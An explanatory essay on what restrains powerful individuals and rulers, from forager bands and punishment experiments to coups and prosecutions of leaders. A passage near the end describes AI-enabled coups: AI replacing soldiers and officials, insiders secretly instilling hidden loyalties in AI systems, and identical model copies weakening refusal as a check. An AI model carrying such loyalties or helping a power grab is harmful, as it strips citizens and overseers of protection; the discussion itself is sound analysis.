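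The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why distance matters so much in 1914, when he was thinking about modern warfare. Suppose that two sides, with A and B fighters, can all shoot at each other. Call a fighter's effectiveness the rate at which he puts opponents out of action, and let it be a on one side and b on the other. Then

A's losses per minute = b × B, and B's losses per minute = a × A.

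It follows that a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the fight, and the sides are evenly matched when a × A² = b × B². This is Lanchester's square law. Five hunters with an effectiveness of 1 each have a fighting strength of 1 × 5² = 25, so a single opponent needs to be 25 times as effective as each of them to match them. Numbers count twice because five hunters shoot five times as often as one, and their opponent can aim at only one of them at a time.

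If the five have to fight him one at a time, as in a narrow passage, he has to win five duels in a row. Under Lanchester's linear law, he is a match for them if he is 5 times as effective as each of them. The same law applies to the ten villagers in the first section, whose strengths simply added up, so one of them needed a strength of 9 to match the other nine. If the nine had bows and all attacked together, he would need a strength of 81, the square of their number.

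Lanchester's laws are only a rough guide for numbers this small. They treat losses as continuous, but a group of five loses whole people, and one lucky shot can end the fight. If each person still standing has a constant chance of scoring a hit at any moment, proportional to his effectiveness, and one hit puts a person out of action, the results are different. The lone man then has an even chance against five attackers at once if he is about 20 times as effective as each of them, and against five in succession if he is nearly 7 times as effective. He therefore has to be about three times as effective to face them together as to face them one by one, compared with five times under Lanchester's laws. Real fights are more complicated, since a man with a poisoned arrow in his leg may go on shooting for a while.

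The same reasoning supports Bingham's point about risk. If a hunter fights an equally good man alone, he has a 50% chance of being hit first. If five hunters attack that man together, each has only about a 4% chance of being hit. Few people would choose to fight alone, but many might join the group attack if they were sure the other four would come. A band needs gossip as well as weapons partly because talking beforehand gives the hunters this assurance.

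### Were foragers always like this?

Some critics think Boehm generalized from one kind of forager to all foragers. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticizes an older tradition of anthropology, in which it includes Boehm, for assuming that the strong egalitarianism common among modern hunter-gatherers was also normal among early human ancestors. Unlike the !Kung, the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest and the Calusa of Florida were relatively settled foragers with real hierarchies. Boehm knew about these groups and limited his claim to bands that remain nomadic.

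In 2022, Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki went further, arguing that today's nomadic bands are a poor guide to the time before farming. Many of these bands live in harsh places, while earlier people also had rich coasts and rivers where they could have settled in large, unequal communities. If Singh and Glowacki are right, reverse dominance was one of several arrangements, not the original human condition. That would seriously weaken Boehm's account of evolution, but it would do much less harm to his account of how nomadic bands restrain people, which rests on observations of living bands.

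Polly Wiessner raised a different doubt in 2005, after analysing 308 conversations among the Ju|'hoansi. People mostly enforced norms by talking, with a good deal of joking and mockery, and harsh punishment was rare. In many laboratory experiments a player has to pay to punish, whereas the Ju|'hoansi had found ways to punish at little loss to themselves. Harsh punishment may be rare because everyone knows what happened to men like /Twi, so a joke is enough, or because most people behave well for other reasons and the threat of killing adds little. Boehm favoured the first explanation, and pointed out that the best sanctions deter people in advance and leave nothing for a visitor to record. That is plausible, but it means that a peaceful band supports his theory just as much as a violent one does.

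Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested whether the Hadza share food because they want equality for its own sake. They asked 117 adults, privately and anonymously, to divide banana chips between themselves and an unnamed person in their camp. According to Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers*, only 40.9% of those who started with more gave any away. Equality came about only when the person deciding had started with less. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, Stibbard-Hawkes compares this with daily life, where anyone who has too much faces many demands to share. The experiment supports Boehm on one point, since most of those who were ahead kept what they had when nobody could press them to share.

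In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) argue that anthropologists should stop defining egalitarian societies by how equal they are and instead study the processes that keep them relatively equal, which they trace largely to self-interest. These processes include bringing down the proud, demanding a share, making decisions by consensus and moving to another camp. In a commentary, *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) reply that people differ in how far their position allows them to use any of these.

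Moving away matters most for the link between trust and parity of power, because it doesn't require the group to be stronger than the bully. Bands can either leave a bully or use force against him, and the ethnographic reports don't show which restrains him more. A strong man may behave well mainly because his neighbours can walk away, and their arrows may matter only on the rare occasions when they can't.

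### When leaders gained stores and followers

Both remedies weaken when people settle down and store food. Gintis and colleagues argue that strong rulers became possible again when cultural changes after the last ice age allowed people to accumulate wealth. A family with a field and a full granary loses most of what it has if it leaves, and a leader who controls the stores can feed people who do nothing but fight for him. Boehm noted that an overbearing leader in a band doesn't control the local resources and usually can't force anyone to keep him. In his 1993 article *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, he wrote that a whole community can readily kill such a man "in the absence of 'bodyguards' or a loyal 'police force'".

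Bodyguards make a chief harder to ambush, and they can also help him defeat a larger number of villagers who don't act together. Suppose that a chief has 20 armed followers and rules 100 villagers with equally good weapons. If the villagers all attacked at once, the square law would give them a strength of 10,000 to the followers' 400. But suppose they attack in groups of ten, as each hamlet loses patience. Each group has a strength of 100, so the followers can defeat three groups and are an even match for a fourth, which makes 40 villagers in all. The chief therefore has good reason to stop the villagers from meeting and to punish the gossip that used to protect them.

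Settling down didn't always lead to this. The Tolowa and the Coastal Yurok of North America lived in permanent villages and stored food, but kept their leaders weak. Boehm thought that most foragers who took up farming or herding stayed egalitarian at first, and that powerful chiefs became common only about five thousand years ago. Force was probably only part of the reason people accepted them. Boehm (2000) observes in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* that a good strong leader brings obvious benefits to a large group, even if he lives far better than anyone else in it. But by the time a bad one took over, the villagers could no longer deal with him as the !Kung had dealt with /Twi, and their best hope was often that his own guards would turn against him.

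## Does punishment still work when the wrongdoer is stronger than the punisher?

Anthropologists cannot change the balance of power in a foraging band to see what happens, but economists can do something similar in the laboratory. They let people pay to fine each other and vary how much each payment takes from the target. In groups, punishment keeps most people cooperating when it costs the punisher little and the target a lot, but mostly fails when it is weak. Between two people of unequal strength, it has helped little, whether the stronger or the weaker one punishes.

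Experiments on punishment usually use the public goods game. In the version in Nikiforakis and Normann's *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2005), four people each receive 20 units of money and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. Everyone then gets 0.4 units for each unit in the pot, no matter who contributed it. A unit in the pot is therefore worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one person contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, he ends with 44 and they end with 24 each.

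The players then see what everyone contributed and can buy punishment points. Suppose a point costs the buyer 1 unit and takes 3 from the target. The free rider gained 12 units by holding back (44 instead of 32), so the other three need to buy five points between them to leave him worse off than if he had contributed. He loses 15 and ends up with 29. But each of the three would rather the other two bought the points.

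Purely selfish players would never punish in the last round, since the target has no later round in which to behave better. Knowing this, nobody would contribute in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In this theory, the strength of the punishment makes no difference because nobody ever punishes.

Real players do punish free riders. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2002 that contributions fell when players could not punish and rose quickly when they could. Players paid to punish even though the groups changed every round and they knew that only strangers would benefit if a free rider reformed.

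### How strong a punishment has to be

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. Nikiforakis and Normann varied this number, which they called the effectiveness of punishment, from 1 to 4, and also ran the game without punishment. Six groups of four played each version, for a total of 120 participants, and each group stayed together for ten rounds.

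| Units the target loses per unit spent | Average contribution (out of 20) | Trend over the ten rounds | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | Fell | 22.81 |
| 1 | 8.05 | Fell | 22.33 |
| 2 | 11.83 | Roughly constant | 23.90 |
| 3 | 15.87 | Rose | 26.15 |
| 4 | 17.03 | Rose | 28.09 |

Contributions in the first round were about the same in all five versions, so the later differences came from what players learned during the game. By the last two rounds, 79% of the players without punishment were contributing nothing, while 75% of those with punishment at an effectiveness of 4 were contributing everything.

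In the first five rounds, players whose punishments had an effectiveness of 1 bought 230 punishment points, while those with an effectiveness of 4 bought 70. The strong punishers spent less and got much more cooperation, presumably because their targets gave in sooner and others didn't want to be punished next.

An effectiveness of 1 is too low, probably because the other three would have to spend more than 12 units of their own to cancel the free rider's gain of 12. That would leave them with slightly less than 20 each on average, which is less than they would have had if nobody had contributed.

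Nikiforakis and Normann concluded that punishment needs an effectiveness of at least 3 to raise contributions over time. That threshold isn't a general law. Two of the six groups at an effectiveness of 1 contributed more than 14 units on average, and one of the groups at 4 contributed only about 10. The threshold probably also depends on how much a player gains by holding back. If the pot paid each player 0.7 per unit instead of 0.4, that gain would be 6 instead of 12, and weaker fines might be enough.

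In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied the cost and impact of punishment with an unusually large pool of participants. They found that cooperation lasts only if punishing costs little and the penalty is large. They attribute this to how much free riding goes unpunished. When punishment becomes expensive, people stop punishing smaller offences, and cooperation then breaks down.

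The two experiments differ on whether punishment that sustains cooperation also raises earnings. Egas and Riedl found that earnings were lowest where punishment did sustain cooperation, because the fines and fees destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. Nikiforakis and Normann found the highest earnings there, but at an effectiveness of 3, groups' total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment only in the seventh round.

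### One strong player among weaker ones

In these experiments, everyone in a group had the same power to punish. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, made one player in each group of four more effective at punishing than the other three. They compared four such arrangements with two in which all players were equally effective.

As Nikiforakis and colleagues explained, unequal power to punish could have either helped or hurt cooperation. One strong player might be able to discipline free riders alone, and everyone would know who should act first. But he would also have less to fear from the others. Suppose each unit he spends on punishment takes 6 units from its target, while each unit the others spend takes 2, so that the average is 3. If the other three each spend one unit on punishing him, he loses 6, whereas he would lose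 9 in a group of equals with the same average. He might therefore stop contributing, and the others might copy him.

On the whole, groups with the same average punishment effectiveness cooperated and earned about as much whether or not one member was stronger. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, but they punished more and earned more.

This suggests that the total power in a group matters more for cooperation than how it is distributed, although the distribution affects who benefits from it. But rough parity of power held throughout, because the weak players could always punish the strong one. Under the rules of the earlier experiment, three weak players who had contributed fully could have taken up to 144 units from him in this example, if they had all been willing to spend everything.

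The weak still have to act together. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play a public goods game in which the effect of punishment depended on how many people chose to punish. Each group passed what it had learned on to the next, through written advice or by sending some of its members. Over these "generations", groups learned to coordinate their punishment.

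### Unequal pairs

Someone who faces a stronger wrongdoer alone cannot coordinate with others to punish them. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired 120 people for 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If both cooperated, each gained 1 unit. If one cheated, the cheat gained 3 and the other lost 2. If both cheated, neither gained or lost anything. After each round, players could give up 1 unit to make their partner lose 1 unit if they were "weak", or 4 units if they were "strong". Players could also sit out any round.

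After a strong player cheated a weak partner who had cooperated, the strong player cooperated in the next round 61% of the time if the partner punished him and 59% of the time if not, which is no real difference. The strong player had gained 2 by cheating and the fine took back only 1, so the fine was too small to meet the deterrence condition even if it was certain.

A strong player's fine was big enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it didn't help either. Weak cheats whose partner had cooperated, whether that partner was weak or strong, cooperated next time in 43% of cases if they weren't punished and 35% if they were. Punishment did much more harm between two strong players, where the figure fell from 71% to 22%. Players responded mainly to what their partners had done in the game itself. Cheats cooperated next time in 48% of cases if their partner had cooperated and 10% if their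 partner had cheated too.

Both weak and strong players cooperated more when they had a strong partner. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with a strong partner and 70% with a weak one. The possibility of a heavy fine may have encouraged cooperation, even though the fines players imposed did not make the recipients more cooperative.

In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), Bone and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 120 people, who could choose any level of cooperation from 0 to 5 instead of all or nothing. They also raised the fine strong players could impose from 4 to 6. Again, punishment by strong players did not increase cooperation.

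Strong players can also use their position to take more than their share. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found that almost half of the people in the stronger position became extortioners. The extortioners adjusted how often they cooperated so that their partners did best by cooperating, while they cooperated less. They earned substantially more than strong players who didn't extort.

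### When punishment turns on the punisher

In most public goods experiments, players can't find out who punished them, so they can't take revenge on that person. When Nikiforakis added a second stage in which players could punish their punishers, cooperation fell significantly, and groups did worse than with no punishment at all.

Players in Bone and colleagues' experiment knew who had punished them. When a strong partner punished them for cheating and then cooperated, weak players retaliated in 21% of cases and strong players in 24%. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people retaliate when it is safe. Losing 1 unit to a weak partner may have been too little to avenge, and since players had only 107 chances to retaliate in total, the result may not hold up elsewhere.

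Outside the laboratory, fear of retaliation does protect people who look dangerous. Bone and colleagues describe a field study in which both men and women were more likely to confront a woman than a man for dropping litter. People who didn't confront anyone most often gave fear of retaliation as the reason. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) found that strangers in everyday situations didn't punish serious violations any more than minor ones, apparently in part because people worried more about the violator's reaction as the offence got worse. This is bad for deterrence, because a larger gain from cheating calls for a larger penalty.

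Some people punish those who have done nothing wrong. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on public goods games played by 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in a few this wiped out the benefit of having punishment. Such antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

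Much antisocial punishment may be revenge. Low contributors can guess that high contributors are fining them, and punish them without waiting to be sure. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no antisocial punishment in the first stage of a game with many punishment stages, where nobody needed to retaliate in advance. It is also unclear whether antisocial punishment causes low cooperation or results from it. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) points out that the evidence across societies is only a correlation, and reports an experiment in which high levels of cooperation led to more antisocial punishment.

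How people see the punisher's motives may matter too. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes a 2025 experiment with 950 people in which one player decided whether to split $20 with another or keep it all, and a third player could take money from the first. Paying some of the punishers a bonus for punishing undermined cooperation. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may also resent punishment by a strong partner, because it puts the partner further ahead and so looks like greed.

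### Punishment among other animals

Bone and colleagues had expected strong players to punish weak ones successfully because biologists often see this in animals. Since Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker reviewed punishment in animal societies in 1995, the usual view has been that dominant animals punish subordinates, who seldom punish them back.

Cleaner fish are the best-studied example. They eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer to bite off the mucus that protects the client's skin, which often makes the client leave. When a male and a female clean the same client, the one that bites gets the mucus, but both lose their meal if the client leaves. The male, who is larger, chases the female when she bites, and she behaves better the next time they work together. She never chases him when he bites. Pairs still give clients better service than single cleaners do.

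Chancellor and Isbell (2008) list cases that complicate this picture. Female red-backed salamanders threaten and bite male partners that have more than one mate, and male lesser grey shrikes attack females that have mated with others. Subordinate animals also sometimes test their superiors, which gives dominant animals a reason to keep punishing.

Punishment by the strong can produce a lot of cooperation without making the strong cooperate. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* describes an evolutionary model in which powerful individuals can punish easily and escape punishment. When power differences were large, a selfish, powerful minority kept everyone else altruistic. Male cleaner fish are in a similar position, except that the fish they clean can swim away.

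### How far the laboratory results carry

The stakes in these experiments were small. Nikiforakis and Normann's participants earned about £11 on average and Bone and colleagues' about £17, and nobody had to decide whether to risk a career or a life. Many of the participants were students in their early twenties, though Egas and Riedl's much larger pool makes it less likely that the importance of cheap, strong punishment is peculiar to students.

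Anonymity probably distorts the results in both directions. Players couldn't gossip about, mock or shun anyone after the session, though the Ju|'hoansi mostly rely on easy sanctions like these. Players also had no reason to fear that someone would retaliate outside.

A more serious limitation is that the computer always collected the fine. A strong player could do more damage than others, but he couldn't refuse to pay. The experiments therefore vary the size of the sanction but not whether it is carried out, so they don't test what happens when the wrongdoer can resist punishment by force. If weak punishment doesn't deter a strong player who has to accept it, it presumably wouldn't deter one who can ignore it.

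## What restrains a ruler who commands the army and police?

If a court fines a dictator, the people who would normally collect the money take their orders from him, but only if they are willing to. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume wrote that nothing was more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

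Rulers' own soldiers sometimes turned against them. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned off the throne. In 1250 the Egyptian sultan's slave soldiers, the mamluks, killed him and soon ruled the country.

Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government is useful and that the ruler has a right to rule, along with their beliefs about who has a right to property. He thought fear was secondary to opinion, because one man's bodily force "can reach but a small way". People fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him, so his power can rest on what Hume called the "presumed opinion of others". A widely hated ruler can therefore survive as long as each soldier expects the others to follow orders, including an order to shoot any soldier who disobeys.

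Rough physical parity between people still exists inside a powerful state. The ruler is about as strong as anyone else, and the rest of the ruler's power comes from other people's obedience, which can disappear quickly. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a huge crowd in Bucharest, and people began to jeer him on live television. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter. Romanians had learned much more about what other Romanians thought, though they were no better armed than before the speech.

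James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution, relied on the same parity in *Federalist 46* (1788). He estimated that the United States could support a standing army of 30,000 men at most, against a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. By Lanchester's square law, each soldier would have to be almost 280 times as effective as a militiaman for the sides to be equal, assuming the whole militia turned up.

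### Why a ruler can abuse half the country

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a sovereign faces two groups, A and B, and keeps power unless both resist him. The sovereign first decides whether to take something from either group, and then each group decides whether to resist, at some loss to itself.

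Some made-up figures show the problem. Each group starts with 10, and holding office is worth 2 to the sovereign. He can take 4 from a group, and resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, he loses office and A gets its property back. Suppose that he takes 4 from A:

| What the groups do | Sovereign | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand by | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Only A resists | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B resists | 6 | 6 | 9 |
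| Both resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B does better by not resisting, whatever A does. A knows this, so it doesn't resist either, and the sovereign gets 6 instead of 2. If he robbed both groups at once, each would have 9 if both resisted and 6 if neither did, so each would want to resist if it expected the other to. A careful sovereign therefore robs one group at a time, and may give the other a share of what he takes.

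B has more reason to help A if the same situation will come up again and A will help only those who have helped it. B then gives up 1 now to avoid losing 4 later. But this works only if B expects the sovereign to target it too. If the sovereign has always targeted A, B may feel safe for generations.

The groups may also disagree about what counts as abuse. For example, B may think a special tax on A is fair. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts should make both groups resist. When the sovereign commits one of these acts, each group knows the other has seen it too.

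Weingast applied this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had worked with the Tories against the rival party, the Whigs. When his successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined against him and he fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things that no king could lawfully do, including keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Such an army would have let a king ignore the rest of the list.

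Elections can give a similar signal. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, points out that citizens see different evidence of how well a ruler is governing, so they have trouble coordinating a protest when he governs badly. But if he cancels an election that the law requires, everyone sees it at the same time.

A written rule still needs people to interpret it. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, argue that citizens have to solve the coordination problem again each time a new dispute arises. In 1994 Hungary's Socialists won a majority of seats with 33% of the vote. Instead of using that majority fully, they accepted a rule that any draft of a new constitution needed the support of four-fifths of the committee writing it, apparently because they feared looking illegitimate. Fidesz, which worried less about this, won about two-thirds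 of the seats in 2010, abolished a four-fifths requirement for drafting a new constitution, and passed one with only its own votes.

Even explicit rules may not protect people who lack power outside them. Myanmar's generals wrote a constitution in 2008 that gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the security ministries. Fearon and Francois (2026) argue in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* that such vetoes aren't enough to protect an old elite, which shares power only while it keeps control in practice. The generals still had that control, and in February 2021, after the army's allies had lost an election badly, they arrested the elected leaders. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast say in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that sustaining a democracy takes a "reciprocal ability to impose costs" on whoever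 breaks the bargain. Myanmar's elected politicians had little ability to impose costs on the army.

### Why a ruler might want a court that can depose him

Generals and ministers can coordinate more easily than ordinary citizens because there are fewer of them and they meet regularly. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a ruler is better off if his generals and ministers can use this advantage against him.

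In Myerson's model, a leader needs captains to win power and then to defeat challengers, who arrive at random. The captains fight in return for an income after victory. But once the leader has won, he can govern without them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to stop paying them. If the captains foresee this, they won't fight for him.

In Myerson's numerical example, the country yields 90 units of income per period and a challenger appears every five periods on average. The leader and his rivals each have 30 captains. A captain will fight for an income of 2.5 per period, so all 30 cost 75 and the leader keeps 15. Allowing for some impatience and the chance that he loses a battle, his position is worth 100 to him. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 360, so everyone knows he will cheat his captains.

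Suppose the captains meet at a court and will depose their leader immediately if he cheats any of them. He then gains nothing by cheating, so they can believe his promises. In the example, a leader who deals with each captain separately can't raise a force if his rivals have more than about 12 captains, but a leader whose court can depose him can raise one against rivals with as many as 38. Competition for power therefore favours rulers whom their own supporters can remove.

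A court works partly by spreading information, as gossip does in a foraging band. If a courtier doesn't turn up, the others will wonder why. But the bargain covers only the leader and his active supporters, whom he pays with everyone else's taxes. Peasants aren't part of the court, and nothing in the model stops the captains from robbing them.

Stalin is a difficult case for this theory. In his 1956 speech denouncing Stalin, Nikita Khrushchev said that 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 were later arrested and shot. Yet Stalin ruled until his death in 1953. One explanation, based on Weingast's game, is that he destroyed his supporters a few at a time while the others stood by and became too frightened to talk to each other.

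Insiders are still the people most likely to remove a dictator. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002. Insiders deposed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32.

In *Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposed a more formal check. He considered the people the primary control on a government, but he wanted "auxiliary precautions" as well. He would give the members of each branch the constitutional means to resist the others and rely on their personal ambition to make them do it. Congress can refuse money to the president, for example, and he can veto its bills. In 2006, the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes pointed out that this check is weakened because politicians are often more loyal to their party than to their branch.

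The check also depends on soldiers respecting it, because the president commands the army and Congress doesn't. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Of its 300 members, 190 got into the chamber, some by climbing fences, and all of them voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The head of the special forces later testified that he hadn't carried out an order from Yoon to drag the lawmakers out. Yoon denied giving the order. If the general's account is right, the vote could take place only because he disobeyed.

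### The arrest of Lavrentiy Beria

After Stalin died, his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, took charge of a ministry that ran both the ordinary and the secret police and had a large force of its own troops. The Kremlin guards also answered to him. The Presidium, the Communist Party's top committee, had the authority to dismiss him. But Khrushchev, a member, recalled in his memoirs that Beria could have had the whole committee arrested by the guards in the next room.

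Khrushchev sounded out the other Presidium members one at a time, any of whom could have reported him. He won over Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, and Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, who could bring in the army. On 26 June 1953 armed officers hid near the Presidium's meeting room. Bulganin's official car had taken some of them past Beria's guards. Khrushchev accused Beria at the meeting. Malenkov then pressed a hidden button, and the war hero Marshal Georgy Zhukov came in with the officers and arrested Beria. They kept him inside until dark so that his guards wouldn't notice, then smuggled him into army custody. Tank units moved into Moscow. A special court sentenced Beria to death in December, and a general shot him the same day.

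The participants' accounts differ in details but agree that Beria's colleagues didn't dare move against him until they had soldiers in place. His own troops never fought for him, because by the time they could have learned of the arrest, he was no longer able to give orders. This is what we would expect from Hume's argument. The Presidium's authority also mattered, because it gave Zhukov's officers a reason to think they were carrying out a lawful arrest rather than a mutiny.

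The plotters against Beria were lucky that the Soviet army and the police were separate forces and that many army officers disliked the secret police. If Beria had commanded both forces, Khrushchev would have had nobody to turn to.

### When a ruler needs fewer people

A ruler who needs less cooperation has less to fear from people who refuse it. One who lives on taxes needs subjects who will work and pay, and many kings also had to keep the support of lenders and merchants. Oil money lets a ruler pay his soldiers while asking little of the public. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that other differences between the countries could explain this. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing resource income didn't generally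 make them more authoritarian. Oil production also depends on workers, and strikes in the Iranian oil fields in 1978 helped bring down the Shah.

Foreign troops are less likely than local ones to sympathise with the people they are fighting. But a ruler who depends on them needs the goodwill of another government, which may be no more reliable than his own troops. Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters kept Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria for years. When rebels attacked in late November 2024, his allies gave him little help and most of his own army didn't fight. Less than two weeks later, he fled to Moscow.

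AI could reduce a ruler's need for cooperation much further. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that it could let a small group, or even one person, seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. A head of state might gradually fill the army and civil service with systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to himself, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to others they help build. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

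A leader who did not need what Myerson calls captains would gain nothing from a court that could depose him. Hume's remark that one man's force cannot reach far would also no longer apply to him.

No one has yet carried out a coup like this, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would be easy. Robots need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people still mostly provide. But a coup may require control of only a few buildings for a few days, after which fear may make people cooperate, as it already does in dictatorships. The leader's opponents could also use AI, which would help them a great deal if their systems were about as good as his. This is why Davidson and colleagues worry most about one group getting far ahead. Soldiers might also refuse to let machines replace them. They would probably object to an army of robots built to obey the president personally, but each step towards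 one could look like ordinary modernisation, especially if a rival country was doing the same.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to test the systems for hidden loyalties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted something like the first idea. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how it wants the models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by making those others unnecessary. The company therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

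A ruler's dependence on people to carry out orders has not always been a strong check. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and his army went in without him.

Copies of one AI model would restrain a ruler less than soldiers do, because the copies are likely to decide alike. Suppose that a coup needs 100 officers, that any one refusal would stop it, and that each officer independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If 100 copies of a single model replace the officers and always decide alike, the same 5% chance of refusal means the coup has a 95% chance of going ahead. Even if the model were 95% likely to refuse, the coup would have a 5% chance, about eight times as high as with the officers. The true gap is probably smaller, since real officers influence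 one another and real copies may not always agree.

The company that trains a model can also retrain it. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it has some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. A ruler who couldn't get what he wanted from Anthropic could go to another supplier or have a system built, and he would then need only the engineers to cooperate.

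## Why do most rulers face a court only after losing power?

Three days after Nicolae Ceaușescu fled Bucharest in December 1989, Romania's new rulers put him before a military court. The trial lasted about an hour, and soldiers shot him and his wife as soon as it ended. Rulers who lose power are now less likely to die that way and more likely to face an ordinary criminal court. But they still rarely face a court before losing power, because until then they usually command the people who would have to arrest, charge and guard them.

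Lutz and Reiger's *Prosecuting Heads of State* (2009) found that prosecutors had charged at least 67 heads of state or government with crimes in office since 1990, compared with only a handful before. Open Society Foundations' *The Era of Accountability* (2009), which presented the book, gave the figure as 69. Axios' *Former leaders have been jailed or charged all over the world* (2022), updated after Donald Trump's conviction in 2024, found that at least 78 countries had jailed or prosecuted a former leader since 2000.

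The best data on convictions come from *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* (Da Ros and Gehrke, 2024), which covers 2,146 leaders of 173 countries who held office for at least a year between 1946 and 2020. It counts only sentences from civilian courts in the leader's own country, so it excludes Ceaușescu, whom a military tribunal sentenced. It includes leaders who were later pardoned or won an appeal. Courts convicted no former leader of corruption before 1970, one in the 1970s, one in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 14 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s. The share of former leaders with a conviction of any kind rose from 2% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2020.

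In Da Ros and Gehrke's data, corruption verdicts came an average of 6.5 years after the leader left office. The data can't show how rarely courts try sitting leaders, because they start in the year a leader leaves office and exclude any years in which the leader returns to power, when immunity usually applies.

Leaving office has become less dangerous for leaders. Da Ros and Gehrke used Archigos, a data set on political leaders, to compare what happened to them within a year of leaving office. More than 30% of those who left between 1960 and 1980 died violently, went to prison or fled abroad, compared with 12% of those who left between 2000 and 2015. Da Ros and Gehrke think that prison straight after office is more likely to be arbitrary, because real trials take years.

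Goemans found in 2008 that leaders whom rivals removed by force were much more likely to suffer one of these fates than leaders who left under the normal rules. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found in 2014 that outgoing dictators did better if they had imposed a constitution before the country became democratic.

### Police, immunity and prosecutors

Before a court can punish anyone, a detective has to investigate, a prosecutor has to bring charges, a judge has to convict and an officer has to take the prisoner away. A ruler, unlike an ordinary shopkeeper, often controls at least one of these people, and any one of them can stop a case.

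Da Ros and Gehrke note that most constitutions either make leaders immune from prosecution while they hold office or require the legislature to act first. A reasonable argument for this protection is that if any prosecutor could put a president on trial, the president's opponents would look for a friendly one, and the voters' choice would count for less. The argument is much weaker once the president has left office, but some protection can continue even then.

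In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided for the first time whether a former president could be prosecuted for what he did as president. It ruled six to three that he has absolute immunity when using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as pardons. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for unofficial ones. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the charge would not threaten the authority or functions of the executive branch. They also can't use official acts as evidence when they charge him with unofficial ones.

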